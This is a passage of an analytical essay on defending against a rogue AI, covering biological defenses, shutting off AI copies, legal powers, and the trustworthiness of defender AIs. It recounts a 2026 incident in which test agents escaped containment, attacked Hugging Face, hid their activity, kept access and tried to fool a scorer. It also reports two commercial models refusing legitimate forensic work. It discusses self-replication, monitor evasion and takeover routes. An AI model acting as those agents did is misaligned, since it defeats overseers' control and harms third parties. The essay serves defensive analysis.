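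Buterin's broader argument holds even if the defenses reduce transmission much less. If air measures cut it by a factor of 1.6, testing by 1.5 (an invented but modest figure) and immunity not at all, the combined factor is 2.4, which brings a disease with an R of 3 down to about 1.3. That is low enough for a 100-day vaccine in the example above. The same reduction would not stop a pathogen as contagious as measles, and an engineered one might be that contagious. But Buterin's aim is a high probability that any attack would at least partly fail, because that might deter an AI that already has a powerful position to lose. He does not claim that such defenses would make a biological war safe.

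The main difficulty is installing all this in time. If the Marche region spent the whole €9 million it offered, each classroom cost about €28,500. Commenters on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a forum discussion started by one of the scenario's writers, raise the same problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, notes that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in defenses built in advance. Buterin answers that an AI economy able to cover fields with factories by 2030 could also fit buildings with lamps and filters. Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, but he expects a leading AI to find another one and doubts that defenders with AI six months behind could keep up. Tom Davidson thinks a six-month gap matters less because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out.

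Building owners can install filters and ventilation now, and neither needs any of that AI to work. Both are also useful in ordinary winters. Shoubridge and colleagues calculate that even a 9 percent reduction would mean 92 fewer infections a year per 1,000 care-home residents. Buterin's other two factors depend on immature technology, and it is also unclear whether people could trust whoever controls AI-run versions of it.

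### Silent spread and mirror-image bacteria

A response that starts only when patients appear would come too late against a pathogen that causes no symptoms for months. If the attacker's pathogen in the example spread unnoticed for 120 days, it would have infected most of the world before anyone fell ill. With transmission halved, about 33,000 people would be catching it per round on day 120, and 29 million per round when a vaccine arrived 100 days later.

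Buterin therefore hopes to detect the pathogen by sequencing environmental samples, which does not depend on symptoms. Sequencing would not need to catch every case, because a pathogen that spreads silently to billions of people leaves genetic traces in many places. In the sewage example, ten times as much sequencing would find the pathogen about 13 days sooner when R is 3 and 34 days sooner when R is 1.5. Passive protection therefore makes surveillance more useful, because the same improvement in sensitivity makes detection earlier by more days when the epidemic is slow.

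Silent spread also has one advantage for defenders. If the pathogen takes months after infection to harm each patient, doctors may be able to treat people in that time. HIV is the best example, because drugs now let carriers live nearly normal lives, though finding an effective combination took about 15 years after AIDS was recognized. Against such a pathogen, a ready supply of broad antiviral drugs might matter more than a vaccine. The Secretariat reports that funding for treatments has fallen more steeply than funding for tests or vaccines.

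Buterin says that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but natural organisms use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the 38 scientists who warned against it in *Science* in December 2024 thought it was probably at least a decade away. They feared that human, animal and plant immune systems, which recognize molecules largely by shape, would often fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it.

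Nearly every part of the rapid response would work poorly against mirror bacteria. Ordinary sequencing uses natural enzymes, which do not read mirror-image DNA, so surveillance could miss the bacteria. Many antibiotics would not fit their targets, and a vaccine might provoke only a weak immune reaction. Filters would still work, because they trap particles by size, and ultraviolet light should damage mirror DNA as it does natural DNA. But if the bacteria could live in soil and infect crops and livestock, reducing transmission between people indoors would not stop them, and a breach could be close to irreversible from the start. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria.

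## Finding and shutting off a rogue AI

Filters and vaccines limit the harm that a rogue AI can do. Responders can also find the computers it runs on and shut them off. That would block all its routes of attack at once, including ones nobody had foreseen. But responders have to find every copy, and the AI can use any delay to make more.

### What a running copy needs

A copy of an AI model needs chips and electricity to run, and a network connection to affect anything beyond its own machine. A copy on rented hardware also needs money. Different people control each of these, so cutting off an AI usually means persuading one of them to act.

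| What the copy needs | Who can cut it off | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The cloud provider, or whoever owns the machine | Someone has to know which machine it is |
| Electricity | The data center or the power company | Every other customer in the building loses power too |
| Money | Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | A copy on a hijacked machine pays no bills |
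| Network connection | The data center or the internet provider | The copy keeps running and can act again if someone reconnects it |

If a copy needs eight chips, as in the earlier chip example, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, one copy costs about $175,000 a year and ninety cost almost $16 million. An AI running on rented machines would have to earn or steal that much, and a bank could end the rentals at the next bill by freezing its accounts. Identity checks on cloud customers would help a provider work out which accounts to close. Electricity use is a poor way to find the AI, because ninety eight-chip servers draw roughly 900 kilowatts, about as much as 750 American homes, and a large data center uses a hundred times that.

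A stored copy is much harder to deal with than a running one. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto enough chips. Once a copy is on a computer that responders don't know about, they can never be sure they have found every copy. For this reserve, the time to harm may therefore be the few hours the weights take to leave the developer's network, although a terabyte of outgoing data is easier to notice than a few short commands.

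### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on response times comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI says that an internal research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

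| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the agents got online |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet | 0 |
| July 11 | Agents first run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | 3 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts the intruder's network access, and the attack ends | 5 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack and begins containment | 12 |
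| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 13 |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 17 |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same model family | 21 |

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, 44 percent of them on Saturday, July 11. Most failed. But OpenAI calculates that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator access on several of Hugging Face's clusters.

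It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the previous Saturday. Both accounts could be true. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and nobody had connected them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

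If two days is right, the reserve is too slow to depend on. Under the earlier model of random delays, a reserve that takes 48 hours on average arrives in time about one time in five against harm that takes 13 hours.

AI did much of the defensive work. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it credits that system with flagging the break-in. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. People closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen passwords and called the police. Neither company has described an AI system cutting off the attacker without human approval.

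The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried to use for the analysis refused to read the logs, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own hardware, and advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident.

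Hugging Face may deserve only part of the credit for ending the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, a day before the access cut, for reasons the team could not determine. The number of hostile actions Hugging Face counted also fell by half that day. Some of the attackers apparently stopped because OpenAI's test runs ended, and a rogue AI on its own hardware would have no such end date.

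### Three chances to stop it earlier

OpenAI could have acted weeks earlier. By May 26, an internal team had seen an agent exchange messages with others through the package service, and had seen agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages at the time. The alert worked, but the people who saw the evidence in May and June did not have it all in one place.

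Another chance came on July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service. Responders found that agents had held administrator control over it for nine days, since June 26. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. Agents found a different flaw and were back online the next day.

OpenAI finally caught the problem on July 19 because agents were attacking its own systems. Some had broken out of their container and taken over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors. Agents from another unreleased model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to make themselves administrators again. One explanation, from people close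 to the investigation cited by Paganini (2026) in *Reuters*, is that OpenAI runs so many tests at once that staff struggle to watch them. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not list them.

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of July 20, responders shut down six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later they found another version still running. OpenAI owned or rented every machine involved and could inspect all of them, yet it took nine days to shut off the last copy it knew of.

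### Whether it resembles an AI that wants to stay free

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions, but METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, though METR understands that OpenAI never built such a check.

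Some of this behavior is what people worried about AI systems escaping control have in mind. The agents hid what they were doing, kept ways to regain access and passed useful discoveries to later agents. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. METR's investigation was limited, since the team had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI tools that it calls often unreliable, but OpenAI's own report supports the main findings.

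Other parts look quite different from an AI trying to survive. As far as either company has reported, the agents never copied their own weights out, so OpenAI could switch them off at any time. OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. The agent also made thousands of failed attempts in one weekend, which an AI trying to stay hidden would probably avoid. Hugging Face's success in spotting this intruder is therefore weak evidence that it would spot a patient one.

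People also disagree about how much the incident shows about AI. The security veteran Jake Williams, quoted in Tom's Hardware, blames poor containment, saying that a model able to do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox". OpenAI says that agents' tendency to compromise its infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that customers get. That is a company's preliminary finding about its own product, and those controls would not help against an AI that somebody runs without them. One of METR's investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not how they then got administrator access at another company within 13 hours.

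### Copies that make copies

METR had already studied the harder case, an AI that copies itself and keeps the copies running. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes an AI that obtains its own weights, earns money by online fraud, buys or rents chips through front companies, and spreads over many small clusters that the authorities struggle to find. METR saw no decisive barrier to this at large scale, but it was reasoning about what future models might do, and no model had replicated this way.

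Researchers have since tested parts of the chain. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had started separate, running copies of themselves, one in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9. The team had prepared the computers, so the models did not need money or a hiding place. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, splits the problem into 20 groups of tasks, including getting resources and keeping copies running. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in nine groups. Models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

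These models are all older than the ones in the July attack. The July agents did several of the things on RepliBench's list on other people's real networks. They found working credentials, took control of outside machines and created accounts to keep their access. Nobody has reported an AI carrying out the whole sequence in the wild, from copying its weights to paying for its own hardware.

If a rogue AI were copying itself, finding and deleting most of the copies would not be enough to stop it. Suppose the number of copies doubles every two days when nobody interferes. Responders would have to delete half of all copies every two days just to keep the number steady. If they deleted 90 percent in one sweep and then stopped, the AI would be back to its old size in less than a week. If they deleted 99.9 percent, it would take about 20 days.

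Two days is an invented figure, and hardware would limit growth long before the AI filled the world's computers, because only a limited number of machines can run a large model. This gives defenders an advantage they lack against the pathogen in the previous section, which can spread through almost any person. Owners of large chip clusters could check their own machines, and with a list of those owners, responders would know whom to call. Chip tracking could help build that list.

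### Vermeer's three last resorts

Responders might still fail to shut off an AI that has copies in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, PEA4361-1, 2025), Michael Vermeer considered three ways to attack such an AI everywhere at once.

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude sends out an **electromagnetic pulse**, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics and cause surges in power lines. Using one against a rogue AI would not require finding the AI first. But it is uncertain how many computers a pulse would disable, and data centers may have shielding and backup generators. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away, while most of the islands' power stayed on. Modern chips may be more fragile than 1962 equipment. Covering every continent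 would take many explosions, would also knock out hospitals and water pumps, and could look to other nuclear powers like the start of a war.

A global internet shutdown would separate a rogue AI's copies and keep them from reaching new machines. Governments can shut down the internet within their own borders. In January 2011, Egypt's government took most of the country offline for about five days by ordering a small number of providers to disconnect. But the global internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no common switch, so nearly every government would have to act together. Even then, the copies would keep running on the machines they already occupied, and some might have satellite or private links. Responders would lose the connections they need to coordinate, and banks and suppliers of food and medicine would lose theirs too.

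Vermeer discusses countering a rogue AI with simple programs that spread through networks and use up the computing power it needs, or with more capable AI systems that hunt it down. Both could be more precise than an electromagnetic pulse and could keep up with an AI that moves between computers. But they would have to enter computers without the owners' consent, and they could get out of control or be subverted by the rogue AI. They would also have to be built and tested years in advance.

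He concludes that none of the three is reliable, because each has limited effect, extremely harmful side effects, or both. Leaders would also hesitate to use the first two. A president who is 60 percent sure that an AI has escaped will not cut off the country's internet, let alone explode nuclear weapons over it. By the time the president is 99 percent sure, the AI may have been loose for weeks. Drastic measures take effect quickly once somebody decides to use them, but that decision probably takes longer than it does for any other measure.

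### An exercise in deciding who did it

To see how officials would make such decisions, Smith, Boudreaux, Vermeer and Predd at RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the players had to work out what it meant for the United States, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

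*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players favored "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else. A government that believes China attacked it will consider retaliating. But if the attacker is actually a rogue AI, the government needs China's help to search Chinese data centers, and it may not get that help after retaliating.

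Many players thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be close to impossible if a rogue AI had spread as far as the scenario described. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. We can't tell from four runs with invented facts whether any of these would work, but we can see where a discussion among informed people stalls.

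The July attack is a real case of the same problem. Hugging Face stopped the intruder without knowing who it was, because closing a flaw and replacing a password work against anyone. But only OpenAI could shut off the source, and it did not know it needed to until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

The two companies found the link by luck. OpenAI's responders, following up their own alert, found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the passwords during its own response. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had turned up a strong clue, the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies shared what they knew, they worked out what had happened in about a day. An agreed place for AI developers and victims to share such clues might have saved most of the week.

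This attribution was also politically easy. Both companies are American, and in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The players in RAND's exercise would probably agree, and in that case officials might have faced a week of uncertainty with only a list of suspects to go on.

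### Who can order a shutdown

OpenAI shut off its own model. If a developer refused to do the same, or the copies were on machines it did not control, somebody would need legal power over other people's computers. As of late 2026, no major government appears to have a law written for that purpose, though several have older or narrower powers they could try to use.

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communications facilities during a war or a threat of war. No president has used it against the internet, and opponents would surely challenge it in court. Tom's Hardware mentions in passing that US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026, until the company changed one of its filters. If that is right, the government can in effect take a commercial model out of service without a shutdown law, as long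 as the company obeys.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving regulators power over the models themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. These powers apply to a product and its developer, so they do not reach a copy on a hijacked server that the developer has lost track of.

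Britain and China can legally restrict communications networks. Under the Communications Act 2003, a British minister can have the regulator suspend a communications provider's services to protect public safety, and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows temporary emergency regulations. China's Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to restrict communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council, the central government's cabinet, approves. Both countries can therefore isolate an AI at home, though it may have copies abroad.

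The nearest precedent for removing an AI from private machines is an FBI operation in 2021. Intruders had exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and left hidden access programs on many thousands of computers. With a court's permission, agents remotely deleted those programs from hundreds of machines in the United States without first asking each owner. The Justice Department announced the operation on April 13, six weeks after Microsoft had made the flaws public. The programs stayed in place throughout those weeks, which a rogue AI would have no reason to do.

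## Whether AI defenders could be trusted, authorized and ready in time

AI systems might do a job like the FBI's server cleanup in hours instead of weeks, since a data center can start a thousand copies of a responder about as easily as one. That makes AI an obvious candidate for a mobile reserve. But people would have to trust it, it would need legal authority to act, and it would have to be strong enough to win. Someone would also have to give the order in time, and someone would have to pay for the reserve while it was idle.

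### Defenses built by the attacker's allies

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin assumes that when the strongest AI turns against humans, other AIs nearly as capable will be on the humans' side. Kokotajlo replies that the AI 2027 scenario contains no such AIs. The leading American company wrongly believes its systems are loyal, and during 2028 it absorbs its American competitors or drives them out of business. Its Chinese rival has raced just as hard and made the same mistake. Somebody else may eventually learn how to build a loyal AI, but by then it will be too late.

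In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argues that AI systems in that world would design the filters, vaccines and secure software, and that the best of them would be allied with the attacker. If one of these protections stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version.

Tom Davidson doubts that a disloyal AI could hold back good defensive ideas unnoticed. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of disloyalty and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo thinks the evidence would never be that clear. He points out that outside experts could list the ten best reforms for limiting OpenAI's power and that OpenAI is quite plausibly doing none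 of them, yet no consensus has formed that this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden answers that OpenAI would respond if the government and most of civil society pushed together, and that a company's staff has at least that much power over its own AI. Kokotajlo agrees that this holds if everybody at the company distrusts the AI, but he expects the leaders to trust it and a few junior employees to worry.

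Davidson's test would catch missing ideas but not a hidden flaw in a design the AI proposed. How much that matters depends on how easily people can check the product. A technician can check a filter with a particle counter, and an engineer can test a relief valve on a bench. An AI that responds to attacks is much harder to check, because it could perform well in every exercise and then deliberately fail in a real attack. Demski's objection is therefore much stronger against an AI reserve than against most fixed defenses.

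Using several AIs from different companies might help if they would report one another. Finnveden expects disloyal AIs to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asks why none would change sides, since people can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI planning to break the law is a less reliable partner. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, or could tell which accusations were true. If ten AIs were plotting and each independently had a 10 percent chance of confessing, the chance that at least one would confess would be 65 percent. If all ten reasoned alike and made the same choice, it would be 10 percent.

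### Correlated failure

Correlated failure means that systems meant to back each other up fail in the same cases. Researchers can partly measure how similar different AI models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed among the wrong answers. In a larger set of models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

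Models from the same company, or built on the same design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When some models graded others, they tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. An AI that checks another AI's work for sabotage could have the same weakness.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, and warns that people will rely more on AI oversight while the overseers' mistakes become more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similar errors in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training with human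 feedback and similar architecture as causes. Some of the models may have seen answers to some questions during training, which would distort the figures.

These studies covered only exam questions and forecasts. They didn't test whether models miss the same intrusions or would betray people under the same conditions. But shared failures could weaken a defense a lot. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of intrusions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss one intrusion in a thousand. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share, all three miss about 5 percent of intrusions, fifty times as many, and adding a fourth monitor with the same blind spot would barely help.

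Correlation between responders' failures does less harm when they work on separate breaches. If failing at even one breach is a disaster, it is better for responders to fail together than separately, as with the reserve's delays in the ten-route example. Defenders therefore need variety most among systems that check the same thing. The checker least like the others may be a person or a simple rule, such as a limit on how much data can leave a building.

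### Lawful defenders, lawless attackers

Even a trustworthy AI may lack permission to do what is needed. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AGIs (AI systems about as generally capable as people) would often fail to stop bad ones. He reasons that attackers have an advantage in some fields, defenders have limited resources, people would not trust even good AGIs enough, and responsible owners would hesitate to use them aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He considers the remaining options extreme and unlikely to happen. They include forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, and letting a friendly AGI defend the world without people being able to correct it.

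People have since been less cautious about using AI for ordinary work than this might suggest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents but only a fifth had mature rules for autonomous ones. Byrnes's view holds up better for aggressive measures. In July, as far as anyone has reported, Hugging Face let AI analyze the attack but not cut off the attacker.

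As a rough rule, people could sensibly authorize a measure in advance if the chance of a real attack exceeds the cost of the measure divided by the cost of the harm it would prevent. This assumes that the measure works and costs the same whether or not the alarm is real. Disconnecting a server for an hour might cost $100,000 and prevent $10 million of damage, so any chance above 1 percent is enough. Cutting off a hospital's network might do $5 million of harm to prevent the same damage, so the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. An AI could disconnect the server by itself, but a person should probably decide whether to cut off the hospital. Many useful steps are inexpensive and reversible, so Byrnes's objection leaves room for a fast reserve with limited powers. The objection matters most when only a drastic step would work.

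Barten and Martin, in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, examine the legal side. A rogue AI can break into servers, steal money, and deceive or hire people as it likes. A defensive AI that obeys its operators has to stay within the law, because the operators are liable for what it does. In return it can have open access to money, staff, communication channels and the authorities. They distinguish five legal forms that it could take:

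| Legal form | What it may do | Where a rogue AI could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' own systems | On any machine whose owner is not a client |
| Police | Act on its own state's territory once somebody breaks the law | Abroad, or by gaining power legally, for instance through persuasion |
| Army | Act abroad under the laws of war | At home, or wherever a strike might start a war |
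| Security service | Run secret operations, perhaps abroad | Where discovery could cause an international crisis |
| Sovereign (an AI that performs a state's functions or closely advises its leader) | Anything the constitution allows | Beyond the state's borders, if other states refuse to help |

The owner's wishes matter too. A developer that has lost control of its AI will usually want it stopped, as OpenAI did. But some owners may want their AI to take power, or not believe it is trying to. In that case only a body with police powers could intervene, and probably only after the AI had broken a law.

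Governments could write looser rules for defensive AI, just as some already have powers to restrict networks. Barten and Martin warn that such rules could threaten people or make their lives worse, and that legislators may not pass them until the public understands the danger. They also note that people might react badly to a defensive AI that broke the law, especially a powerful one. Courts could reduce the delay by approving narrow actions beforehand, such as removing one identified program from any machine in the country, though this would not help with machines abroad.

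### Whether one decisive route is enough

Barten and Martin also state what they call the single domain theorem, that the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain and winning there is enough for a takeover. The logic is hard to dispute, since it restates the series system that Azaiez and Bier studied. If any one of ten routes were enough for a takeover, and the defense of each held 99 percent of the time independently, all ten defenses would hold only about 90 percent of the time.

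The theorem assumes an answer to the hard question of whether any single domain is decisive. In estimates they call speculative, Barten and Martin judge that attackers have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyberattack, while the balance in mass persuasion and physical defense is unclear or depends on the case. But an advantage does not by itself amount to a takeover, since a pathogen that kills many people does not give an AI the factories and power stations it needs to keep running.

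Their own example of a decisive route also has several steps. An AI escapes from training, persuades somebody to copy it to a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do so again. Although this one route is enough for the attacker, the defender can stop it by interrupting any one step. If each of the four steps worked half the time, the plan would work about 6 percent of the time. The theorem is most worrying where a route is short and its damage is irreversible.

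They illustrate the case for several layers with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its safety tests, then hides extra copies of itself and gets into warehouse control systems. Security software run by a separate body detects unusual encrypted traffic, and another monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power. A crisis center combines the two warnings, and human operators isolate the AI in time. The story proves little, because its writers decided that the later layers would work. But it does include a place to combine separate warnings, which was missing in July 2026.

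### Does it take a superintelligence?

Many people who worry about AI assume that only a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could stop another one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states this as a hypothesis and points out that if people need a group of superintelligent agents to hold back one, the group could itself take over by acting together. A reserve of AI defenders strong enough to win would then be a new threat.

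Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. Somewhat weaker AI agents could do much of the work, and so could AI tools with no goals of their own, such as a program that only searches for software flaws. People can also verify some ordinary technology themselves, and defense may be easier than attack in some fields. But he is pessimistic about people defending themselves with only weak AI. A superintelligence might use a plan that no human would have thought of, or one that people couldn't recognize, even as it happened, without help from very capable AI.

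The opposing view is that defenders would have far more resources. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive a superintelligence that does not share its goals. He introduces the argument with the example of North Korea, which has a hostile leader and dozens of nuclear bombs. In the essay's discussion on LessWrong, he explains that a rogue AI could be kept at bay if others dominated it as the United States dominates North Korea, a much larger gap than the one between the United States and Russia.

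Defenders could greatly outnumber a rogue AI. In the earlier rental example, a rogue AI could run about 90 copies of itself. Defenders with a cluster of 100,000 chips would run 12,500 copies, more than 130 times as many, and could use them to watch nearly everything. In Carlsmith's example, an AI needs five forbidden actions to escape and its overseers check one action in a thousand, so it escapes 99.5 percent of the time. If they checked one in ten, it would escape 59 percent of the time, and if they checked half, 3 percent. These figures assume that checkers recognize any forbidden action they see and can block it in time.

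Barak's argument for detection depends on the same repetition. He writes that an attacker who wants a dangerous answer from an AI that refuses such requests has to succeed only once, but an attacker trying to stay hidden has to succeed with every request. Even a small chance of being noticed adds up quickly, as it did over the 32 steps of the simulated network attack.

But the computing power helps defenders only if the AI running on it is loyal. If the escaped model is a copy of the one in the big cluster, the defenders' 12,500 copies may be disloyal too. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could have the advantage if they coordinated. Another commenter on Barak's essay adds that several dangerous technologies might arrive within a few years, and defenders would have to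 cope with each of them. A defense that is possible in principle may also not be ready in time. People in 1825, for example, could not have stopped an approaching asteroid.

So neither side can make its case from the amount of computing power alone. Holding a large majority of it would help defenders against an early rogue AI running on rented chips, as long as they had a different model they had good reason to trust. It would help much less once disloyal systems had spread through the economy.

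### Sheep, wolves and the chain of command

Who should command such a reserve? Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", putting more effort into making people and places hard to harm than into a central power that watches everyone for threats. He argues that among rival states no one power can watch everybody, and that trying would make the others feel threatened. A powerful AI could also take over a central defense and turn it against the people it protects.

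Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is feasible. But societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because nobody can wear body armor all day. With superintelligence, he thinks it is essential that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy, and less important that weaker ones are.

Buterin says that his defenses depend on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all. Buterin thinks this could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy from one supplier or combine local and open-source technology.
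- The leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defenses at once. This rests on his view that software security will in the end favor defenders.
- The leading AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Kokotajlo accepts that meeting these conditions could prevent a sudden, complete defeat, but he doesn't think it would win a war. France, for example, might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggests that a government could buy AI for its armed forces from several companies so that no one system commands every unit, although he worries that the systems might all be disloyal and work together.

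The choice between central and local command depends on which losses matter most. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over any given command system. With one central system, the attacker gains control of everything 5 percent of the time. With ten independent local systems, it gains at least one 40 percent of the time but almost never gains all ten. Local command is better if the aim is for some places to survive and help the rest, but central command is better if losing one place is a disaster for everybody, as it would be if the attacker used it to release a pathogen. If all ten local systems run the same model, they are more likely to fail together, which removes much of the benefit of having ten.

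A central reserve can also send everything it has to one breach, and it receives warnings from everywhere. Defenders could keep some of both benefits by sharing warnings and tools centrally while each hospital, city or country decides whether to act on its own systems. Action would be slower wherever the local decision-maker is unavailable or unconvinced.

### Talking officials out of it

An attacker that could persuade the person in charge to hold back the reserve might not need to defeat it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it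 again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on an unrelated topic.

The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters still trailed the AI after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against it and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the control conversation, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

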